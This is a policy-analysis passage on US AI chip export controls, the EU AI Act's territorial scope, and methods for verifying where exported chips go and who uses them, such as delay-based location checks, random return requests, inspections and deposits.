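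The number of chips that went through this gap is very uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats a figure of hundreds of thousands from one anonymous South China Morning Post source. If Chinese subsidiaries bought 200,000 chips with the B200's performance, they gained the computing power of 460,000 H100s, close to the earlier estimate for Huawei's total output in 2025. One source is weak evidence for a number that large, but the gap may have given Chinese companies more computing power in a year than smuggling did. The guidance let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

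In September 2025, what lawyers call the affiliates rule gave the Entity List an ownership test as well. It extends listings to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Holland & Knight's *BIS Expands Impact of US Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* adds that the rule covers companies owned by firms on the Military End-User List and by some firms under Treasury sanctions. Exporters, who could previously look up a customer's name, would have to find out who owns it.

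The affiliates rule blocks the easiest way to avoid controls, which is to open a subsidiary under a new name. It is less effective against a listed company that cuts its stake in a reseller from 50% to 49% by selling shares to a friendly investor. It also misses control exercised by means other than shares, such as a loan or a supply contract. A lower ownership threshold would catch more of these arrangements but also restrict more companies whose listed shareholder has no say in how they operate.

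The rule was in force for only six weeks, so BIS has had little chance to learn how well it works. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) reports that the White House announced the rule's suspension after trade talks with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends it through 10 January 2027. The first suspension lasted a year and the extension only two months, which suggests that officials wanted to keep the rule available for bargaining with China.

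A company can also move its headquarters. Manus, a developer of AI agents founded in China, relocated to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, Chinese officials opened a review of the deal, so leaving China on paper did not free the company from the Chinese government. A nominal move costs much less than a real one, which requires relocating managers and engineers, so investigators may need to check where the managers actually work.

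### Where the technology came from

The Foreign Direct Product Rule is so important to the chip controls because it covers foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Removing that technology from a chip is harder than removing a Chinese parent from a company's ownership chart. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that the November 2026 rule keeps this control's worldwide scope while removing most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

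Foundries also have to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Without that presumption, a designer could describe an AI chip as something harmless and have a foundry make it. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

The November rule also changes how US export law treats American parts in foreign products. The law normally disregards controlled American content worth up to 25% of a product's value for most destinations, so a foreign-built machine worth $1 million that contained $200,000 of controlled American parts would usually be exempt. The rule removes this allowance when somebody in the supply chain knows that the machine is for a data center the rule restricts.

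A control based on origin does not cover a chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese foundry makes without the covered technology. It also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to replace American tools. Replacing them is slow and costly, so the control may work for years, but manufacturers that succeed escape it permanently. Moving servers to another country, by contrast, avoids controls only until BIS adds that country to a list.

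The AI Diffusion Rule used the reach of American technology to require a licence for advanced chips worldwide, then relaxed the requirement according to how much the US government trusted each country. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* describes three tiers. The United States and 18 other countries, including Australia, Canada and Germany, were in the top tier and faced few restrictions. China and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could not buy the chips. Most countries were in the middle tier.

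Each country in the middle tier could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 through 2027. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that BIS could double a country's allocation if its government committed to protecting the chips. Large cloud companies from the top tier could obtain a general authorisation to build elsewhere under detailed conditions set by BIS, including a requirement to place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier.

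A smuggler would have gained little by moving from Malaysia to Thailand, because the same cap applied in both. In Elsayyad and Konrad's terms, this was close to a joint closure of all the havens. However, small orders did not count towards the national cap. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts this exemption at about 1,700 H100s per company. A smuggling ring can fairly easily register thirty companies, which could have brought in 51,000 chips by each using the exemption in full, more than the cap allowed.

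BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. It justified the decision in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) by saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. The Commerce Department has since ruled out bringing the rule back, calling it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

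The diplomatic complaint had merit because the middle tier included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, a hegemon that makes heavy demands on everyone gives everyone a reason to look for another supplier. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that cloud companies tend to build where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives, and these places are not always closely aligned with Washington or well protected from Beijing. If a narrower control leaves them out, BIS has to add them one at a time after the data centers are running, as it did with Malaysia.

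### What the buyer does with the chip

When BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it tried to rely partly on how buyers used their chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a policy statement warning companies that older catch-all controls could apply if they knew customers would train AI models on the chips. BIS was mainly concerned about models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Data center operators seldom know what a customer's model is for, so the warning probably applied to very few rentals.

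The rule of 19 November 2026 depends on facts that are easier to establish, namely how much computing a data center supplies and to whom. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips will go into a data center, in any country, that gives restricted customers access to more than 12,000,000 of aggregate TPP. These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country in group D:5, such as China. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to ask.

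An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,830, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule's figures match this, since 790 million TPP divided by 50,000 chips is 15,800 per chip. Standard servers hold eight H100s, so a data center reaches the limit with 95 servers. It takes only about 330 of the faster B200 chips to reach it. The Jakarta data center would have roughly seven times the threshold, while Shenzhen University's cloud account would fall far below it.

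| Limit | Aggregate TPP | Approximate number of H100s | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, national cap | 790 million | 50,000 | Chips sent to one middle-tier country, 2025–2027 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | 27 million | 1,700 | Chips for one buyer, outside the cap |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 | Computing that one data center, or a linked group, supplies to Chinese companies |

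A renter just below the threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, in about five months. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which computes about as fast as an H100. That would take 3,680 hours on 758 chips. The threshold is much more of an obstacle to a company that wants to train a larger model, or to train many models quickly.

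A customer could try to get around the rule by renting 700 chips from each of ten data centers. To prevent this, the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across ten sites requires this kind of connection, but running a finished model doesn't, because each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than inference, and inference is also where Chinese chips compete best.

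The firm advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. That may be sound compliance advice, but it also shows how the aggregation test could encourage companies to reorganise their networks without supplying any less computing.

**Changes of use.** Suppose a Thai operator imports 2,000 chips to serve a local bank, and in 2028 a Chinese laboratory replaces the bank as the customer. US law treats a change in the end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody has moved or sold the chips, and the November rule requires a licence for this transfer. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips at that point, even if they had no part in the original export. It covers changes that a check at the time of sale would miss, but it works only if somebody learns of the new customer.

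Data centers that already supplied this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If BIS takes its usual 62 days to decide, an operator has about four weeks to prepare its application. BIS warns that an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". A data center that keeps running the chips it has may not be exporting or transferring anything, which probably explains why the threat concerns its next purchase. The threat should work on a growing cloud company that needs new chips every year, but an operator that plans to run its existing servers until they wear out has much less to lose.

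The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media user or products for a shopper, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exempts a large and ordinary part of Chinese internet companies' business abroad. But the chips that rank videos can also train language models, and a company could switch them from one task to the other in software. The exception's reliability therefore depends on how well the operator knows what its customers run.

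Exports to the five added countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) need a licence whatever the use, even when the buyer has no Chinese connection. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. This is much faster than the procedure for the EU's export ban on Kyrgyzstan, which required all member states to agree. Until the secretary adds it, an unlisted country such as the Philippines remains open to data centers that have no Chinese customers, and to some that conceal the ones they have.

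According to Stan, the exemption for American-owned buyers requires monthly reports. It doesn't exempt them from the separate control on serving Chinese customers. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a country licence, but not if it intends to rent a thousand H100s there to a Shanghai laboratory. The exemption also creates a new reason for arbitrage, because a Malaysian operator might look for an American parent to qualify. The US government may welcome that if the parent really controls the business, but it would gain little if the parent were a shell company.

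BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties beyond import restrictions. It could add licence requirements for them or downgrade their status in the export control system. It could also put the companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. Governments other than China's have so far been mostly cooperative. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

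#### Objections to the November rule

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to submit formal comments, so the published objections are still mostly those of lawyers and trade associations. The most serious objection concerns rentals made before the rule. BIS told cloud companies in its 2009 and 2014 opinions that renting out computing was outside the regulations, and Morrison Foerster disputes several of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already needed a licence to sell a chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, so allowing the same subsidiary to rent the chip made the restriction easy to avoid. This is a good argument for the new control, but a weaker one for treating earlier rentals as violations, since an operator who relied on BIS's own advice had little reason to expect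 a different answer.

A second, procedural objection is that BIS put the rule into effect before receiving any comments. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve such interim final rules for emergencies, and that Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law that lets it skip the usual notice. Advance notice would have given traders time to stock up, but four years had passed since the first chip rules, and a consultation might have produced a better test for linked data centers.

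The third objection is that the rule burdens exporters, foundries and data centers, which must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. A small operator may find it cheaper to refuse every Chinese customer. The threshold and the recommender exception partly meet this concern. BIS will also decide licence applications case by case, and qualifying shipments already on their way are protected for 30 days. These concessions do not address the Brazilian software industry's complaint about the exemption for American-owned buyers.

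The rule also has a gap inside the United States. It regulates exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and installing a chip in Virginia is none of these, so a Chinese company that rents from an American data center seems to be outside the new control. American officials can investigate such a data center much more easily than one in Johor, so the risk may be smaller. But a company with nothing to hide might find the United States the least regulated place to rent computing power. Lawler's bill would regulate remote access directly, wherever the chips are.

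### Which market feels the effect

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its scope on the people an AI system affects. Article 2 covers any provider that places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is. It also covers providers and users outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Suppose a German employer sends job applications to a company in India, which ranks the candidates with an AI system on an Indian server and sends the ranking back. Nobody has sold the system in Europe or run it there. The EU AI Act still applies because the employer uses the output in Germany, whereas a law based on the server's location would not. The Act's recitals give outsourcing as a reason for this rule, but they refer to output "intended" for use in the Union. If a client forwards a report to Paris without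 telling the provider, the provider might cite that word to argue that the Act doesn't apply to it.

A company can't escape this kind of rule by moving its servers and headquarters. It has to give up its European customers, or at least hide them, which for most large developers is a much greater loss than the cost of compliance. If a company does leave the European market, the EU has still achieved part of its aim, because the system no longer affects people there. The chip controls, by contrast, are meant to limit what Chinese companies can do anywhere, so a customer can defeat them just by moving abroad.

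The market test also has weaknesses. It works best on companies that want to do lawful business in Europe. The EU may find it hard to learn that a ranking came from an AI system in India, and harder to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. A developer that trains a powerful model in California and uses it only for its own research there has placed nothing on the European market. Someone in a third country could also use an unregulated model to attack European computers, and would be unlikely to register as a provider.

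Companies that stay in the market can try to change how the law classifies them. Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian study this in *Red Teaming AI Policy: A Taxonomy of Avoision and the EU AI Act* (2025). "Avoision" is Katz's word for conduct between lawful avoidance and evasion. The paper sorts possible strategies by how far the Act already applies to the company, which may try to stay outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or avoid a category with heavier duties.

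The job ranking company might claim that none of its output goes to Europe, to fall outside the Act's scope. A developer might describe a commercial trial as research to obtain an exemption. The third strategy is to stay under a threshold, much as Nvidia did when it redesigned a chip to make the A800. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid this presumption. Officials can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, which makes this form of avoidance less reliable.

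Yew and colleagues try to anticipate how companies might behave, as a security team attacks its own system to find weaknesses. Their taxonomy is not evidence that companies already use each strategy or that regulators would accept it.

In *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage and Regulatory Capture*, Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold argue that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property law to compete for an industry, while companies try to influence the result. If national rules differ, companies can look for the most favourable ones. If each government extends its rules abroad to prevent this, companies face overlapping and perhaps contradictory duties, and the market fragments. Lancieri and colleagues expect some governments with similar interests to form groups and harmonise their rules, but they also see strong pressures towards isolation.

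The November rule illustrates this trade-off. It reduces arbitrage by applying to American chips in every country, but it also makes a Malaysian data center answerable to the US government as well as its own. A club of countries with one set of customer rules would spare the data center some conflicting demands, but its members would have to agree on which customers to refuse.

### Whether developers have moved, withheld products or complied

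Examples of companies threatening to leave a jurisdiction are easier to find than examples of companies leaving. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might cease operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but a few days later he said it had no plans to leave. No leading developer is known to have moved its headquarters to avoid the Act. Moving would achieve little because the Act would still apply to products sold in Europe. Manus did move, but it left China, and its reasons had more to do with American investment and Chinese ties than with AI safety law.

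Companies more often withhold products. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its multimodal models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. Its licence for Llama 3.2 barred individuals and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions. But the licence allowed Europeans to use products that other companies had built with those models, so the restriction affected European developers more than the public. Apple delayed several AI features in Europe the same year because of EU competition law, and released most of them in 2025.

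These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, since the disputes mainly concerned data protection and competition. They do suggest that a developer would rather delay one product than abandon the market. Products that companies never developed because of a law would not appear in this record.

Most large developers have chosen to comply, at least formally. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which offers a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act. Signing takes less effort than changing how a company trains and tests its models, so the signatures show that developers want to stay in Europe, but they don't show how much developers have changed their practices.

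The AI Act and the chip controls differ largely in the incentives they create. OpenAI can keep its European revenue by complying with the AI Act, but a Chinese laboratory cannot get the fastest Nvidia chips by complying with the chip controls, so it has a strong incentive to look for a way around them.

### Licences for access to models

A customer who can use a powerful model doesn't need the chips that trained it. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this by controlling model weights, but only those of closed models (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). BIS never enforced that control, and the November 2026 rule removed the classification it depended on.

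In June 2026, the US government used a narrower instrument, a letter that imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models. An official can write to one company much faster than an agency can draft a general rule, and can name the exact models that cause concern. But a letter addressed to one developer does not bind its competitors. A customer who cannot use an Anthropic model may turn to a similar one from another company, such as a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

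Access to a hosted model is nonetheless easier to control than access to a chip. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, sees each request and can close an account within minutes. Anthropic had already adopted its own ownership test in September 2025, when it barred companies more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operated. Customers can get around such controls by buying access through a reseller or giving a false address, and they can also train a cheaper model on the answers they receive. Both the licence and the company's own ban therefore depend on whether the developer can tell, for example, that an account in Singapore belongs to a laboratory in Shanghai.

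## What tests show about verifying chips and buyers

A chip seller has a harder task than the developer of a hosted model, because it usually can't observe its product after delivery. The buyer declares where the chips will go and who will use them, and a smuggler will lie about both. Verification means gathering evidence of both that doesn't depend on the buyer's word. It raises p, the reseller's chance of getting caught, and can do so long after customs has cleared the shipment.

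It could also speed up detection, since the American charges often came years after the chips shipped. A manufacturer that noticed missing servers within a month could at least refuse the customer's next order. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the chip rules rely on regulators to check end users after a sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

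### Ten methods and their ratings

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. It rates a method's effectiveness as high if brokers, companies hiding behind shell firms and well-funded organisations linked to a state would all struggle to evade it. A medium rating means a sophisticated smuggler could evade the method, and a low rating means a moderately resourced one could do so alone. The last column of the table adds the evidence from practice or tests.

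| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | False papers in several court cases |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Long use elsewhere; allegedly deceived in one chip case |
| Video inspection with fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup | Similar cameras at nuclear sites |
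| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Judgement |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Arithmetic only |
| Location check by delay | Novel | High | Not invasive | Prototype on the H100 |
| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive | Exporters already do simpler ones |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive | Judgement |
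| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Judgement |
| Audits of rented computing | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive | Cloud companies already keep billing data |

The authors say the ratings reflect their own judgement rather than trials. They are useful as a ranking by informed people, but some look generous. On-site inspection gets a high rating even though inspectors were present during the one alleged deception in the table. Each rating also applies only within the method's scope, so a method that reliably shows a chip is in Malaysia may reveal nothing about the company renting it.

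### Measuring distance by delay

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. To check a chip's location, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

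The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the distance in kilometres is at most

d = 200,000 × t / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 6 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, which is consistent with a data center in Johor. The nearest Chinese data centers, on the island of Hainan, are about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from one would take at least 20 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

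The method's main technical weakness is that busy networks delay replies. The verifier has to accept slower replies from honest chips, and every extra millisecond it allows adds about 100 kilometres to the possible distance. When Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a 5G mobile network, honest replies over an ordinary connection varied by 39 milliseconds. That leaves an uncertainty of about 3,900 kilometres, too much to tell Malaysia from China. Their design, which puts a radio inside the chip's package and uses a faster type of 5G service, reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. They have not built the hardware, and they simulated one chip per mobile cell, whereas a real cell might serve thousands.

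Honest chips will also fail the test sometimes. Rajaraman and colleagues set their limit so that one honest reply in a thousand is too slow, and they flag a chip only if at least nine of its last thousand replies fail. If failures are independent, this rule wrongly flags about one honest chip in a million for every thousand replies. Failures would not be independent if a network fault slowed replies from every chip in a building at once, so an investigator should probably rule out a fault before suspecting the owner.

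Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype of the delay method on the H100 chip, which is the closest thing to a working test. The prototype shows that existing chips can answer such challenges, but not how well a whole network of landmarks would perform against people trying to deceive it, for example by interfering with the timing or taking over a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and registering each chip to a particular site.

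Nvidia announced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, says the software lets customers monitor chips across their data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not discuss whether the technology could prevent smuggling. The company is also developing checks that estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, starting with its Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install the software, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that whoever runs it can remove it. It should help an honest company find stolen servers, but a smuggler has no reason to use it unless Nvidia makes repairs or future deliveries depend on it.

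Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The highest annual figure is about the price of 310 B300 chips.

A larger problem is that the method works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect diversion from a warehouse or a ship. BIS could partly make up for this by requiring every exported chip to report from its approved data center within, say, 60 days of delivery and treating a missing report as a warning of diversion. This wouldn't recover the chip, but BIS would learn of the loss much sooner than it does now.

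### Inspections and return requests

An inspector can count the chips in a data center and compare their serial numbers with the export records. But she needs to know how many chips should be there, and BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require buyers to keep inventory logs. BIS does require data centers approved in advance under its Validated End User program to keep these logs and to report twice a year.

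In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people who meet them and confirm that the equipment runs. Reading a serial number is quicker than using a running chip's key to verify its identity, but it provides much weaker evidence. Video inspection is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage, so an auditor should give staff unexpected instructions during the call.

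Random return requests reverse the procedure. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office in the same country. If a fraction f of the owner's chips is missing and BIS requests n of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips in a fleet are missing, 60 requests give a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. The same chance takes 299 requests if 1% are missing and about 3,000 if 0.1% are missing. The size of the fleet hardly matters once it is large, so 60 requests work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000, which makes sampling attractive to a small agency. But 1% of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips, worth $40 million at the price of a B300, so a company could divert a valuable shipment and have a fair chance of passing a smaller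 sample, such as 60 requests.

The calculation assumes that BIS has a complete register, chooses at random and keeps its choice secret until it makes the request. It also assumes that a diverted chip can't return before the deadline and that staff would recognise a substitute. A complete register would be the hardest of these to achieve, because BIS would need information from re-exporters and foreign governments that may not want to cooperate.

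Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. If an honest company failed to record one year's replacements, a sample of 299 would include at least one of the discarded chips about 74% of the time. Regulators should therefore ask about a missing chip before penalizing its owner, and owners need an easy way to report replacements.

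BIS could also spread its requests over time. If 5% of a company's chips are missing, ten requests a month would give BIS a 40% chance of finding a missing chip in the first month and a 95% chance within six months. Small, frequent samples reveal a large diversion early and keep the owner uncertain for as long as it has the chips.

A reseller that has sent all its servers to China would fail the first return request. But it may have closed by then, in which case the request would reveal the crime without anybody being punished. Return requests should have more effect on a cloud company that has diverted a small share of its servers and wants to stay in business.

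Avellar and Grunewald expect that handing over chips would cause owners little disruption, since data centers already replace faulty chips and BIS could lend spares. Their evidence comes from older servers, though, and removing a chip from a newer, densely integrated rack may be harder. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those governments might object to an American agency ordering local companies to hand over their property within two days, even temporarily.

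### Checking customers and their use of chips

None of these methods identifies the person using a chip. Exporters try to do that before the sale, through know-your-customer checks. For now, they mostly collect documents such as a company's registration, address and accounts. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would have them also record the owners and their shares, the directors, the intended use and the address of the data center. The exporter would then screen all the names against the government's lists, probably with commercial software that searches company records for hidden links.

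A check on a buyer can reveal that a new firm in Kuala Lumpur belongs to a company in Shenzhen. It depends on accurate records, and it can't show what the buyer does later. It also covers only part of the market. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors. A few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply a great many small resellers around the world. Since a smuggler can replace a reseller much more easily than a distributor, checking what the distributors sell and to whom is probably the best use of limited effort.

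Exporters could hire auditors to confirm that they have made these checks properly. BIS would accredit the auditors, but no system for doing so exists yet. Audits would add many inspectors without adding government staff, but an auditor who depends on an exporter for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. BIS could reduce that conflict by assigning auditors itself and withdrawing accreditation from those who miss obvious problems.

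Rented computing needs a different audit, in which a cloud company reports how much work each customer's chips have done. The calculation is

operations = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips.

A customer running 758 H100s, the limit in the November 2026 rule, at 40% of peak speed for 90 days would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule counts the computing power that a data center makes available, so an auditor would mainly need to establish which customers have access and who owns those customers. The operation count would help show whether a customer trained a large model. A customer that splits its work among several cloud companies could still look small to each one unless the companies share information.

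Software can also help identify what customers are doing. According to Ansari, classifiers using signs such as power consumption and network traffic have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The test took place in a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy can still produce many false alarms. If 100 jobs in 1,000 are AI training and the error rate is the same for all jobs, the software will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 45.

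Chips that count their own operations would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them fully, and another four years to put enough of them into use.

### Making sellers want to know

A seller's willingness to check depends partly on who is liable when a chip is diverted. Nvidia and the server makers are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. If an order has warning signs, they have a duty to ask questions. The November rule's due diligence duties build on the same standard. BIS can fine foreign resellers on its own authority, but prosecutors need to have them extradited to put them on trial.

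The knowledge standard protects an honest company that a customer has deceived. It also gives sellers little reason to investigate beyond the warning signs, because a thorough check may turn up something that stops the sale. The government could change this incentive with stricter liability, deposits or rewards for informants. The invented figures below illustrate how each measure would work, but they don't estimate how effective it would be.

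Under strict liability, a seller pays for a diverted chip whether or not it knew. Suppose a reseller diverts a fifth of the chips it buys, the authorities discover a tenth of those, and the seller owes $60,000 for each discovery. Its expected cost is

0.2 × 0.1 × 60,000 = $1,200

for every chip it sells to that reseller. A check that costs $200 a chip and halves the diversion would save the seller $600, so it would want to make the check. But it might find it even simpler to stop supplying small companies in Southeast Asia, including the honest ones. Strict liability also does nothing about diversion that nobody discovers.

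A government can require a deposit that the buyer pays at delivery and gets back if the chip keeps passing its checks. A shell company can't escape this penalty by disappearing, as it could with a fine, because the government already has the money. In the earlier example, the reseller earns $12,000 on a smuggled chip before any penalty. If she has an 80% chance of losing her deposit, a deposit of just over $15,000 makes smuggling unprofitable. At 8% interest, that deposit would cost an honest buyer about $1,200 a year, or 3% of the price of a B300. But if the markup reached $95,000, the deposit would have to be about $115,000, nearly three times the price of the chip, and few honest buyers could afford that on a large order.

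Rewards for informants make use of what people inside a scheme already know. If five people know about a diversion and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. If every report leads to a penalty, that exceeds the 20% at which smuggling became unprofitable in the earlier example of late punishment. The government might have to fund the rewards itself, because a bankrupt shell company would pay no fine from which to fund them. Informants in a country that tolerates the trade also take a considerable risk.

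Deposits therefore seem best suited to new companies with few assets, and strict liability to large distributors with a lot to lose. Of the three, only rewards need neither a chip register nor a working location check.

### What BIS can afford to check

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald judge that this would still leave the agency short of resources, and that its technology is out of date. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at 23 million H100 equivalents, or about 10 million chips if all of them perform like the B200. If BIS spent the whole $450 million on checking those chips, it would have $45 for each, about 0.1% of a chip's price. Many of the chips stay in the United States and need no check, but the budget also has to cover every other product that BIS controls.

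Staff are even scarcer. BIS has had several hundred employees in recent years and only around a dozen export control officers posted abroad. If twelve officers each inspected two sites a week for 48 weeks, they would make 1,152 visits a year, which would have to cover machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips.

Better detection alone would not solve this problem. Suppose a location check notices 90% of missing chips, BIS follows up one alert in five, and half of those investigations end in a penalty. The chance of punishment is then

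0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9%,

which is too low to deter the reseller in the earlier example. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods in which companies and auditors do most of the work. They also suggest an online platform where language models would review export documents and compare them with licences, leaving officials to deal with the suspicious cases. BIS could make an unexplained alert block the customer's next delivery automatically, which would impose a cost even if no investigator ever opened the file.

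### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs the bill. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

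The June text would let the Commerce Department choose among four kinds of "chip security mechanism": periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, location checks based on communication delay, and any other method Commerce finds reliable. The company statements mainly suit American cloud companies, because an American company making one must show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could apply different methods to different regions and companies. It could also carry out the bill, which the press often calls a tracking bill, without tracking any chips electronically.

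| Step in the June text | Deadline | If enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on suitable methods | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule takes shape and exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger methods | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger methods | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

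In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that these periods are too long. The original bill of May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms. By December 2027, Nvidia will have sold another year's worth of chips. The requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it would not automatically cover chips already abroad. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random. The sampling arithmetic supports this criticism, since an owner who knows the date and serial numbers in advance can have those chips in place.

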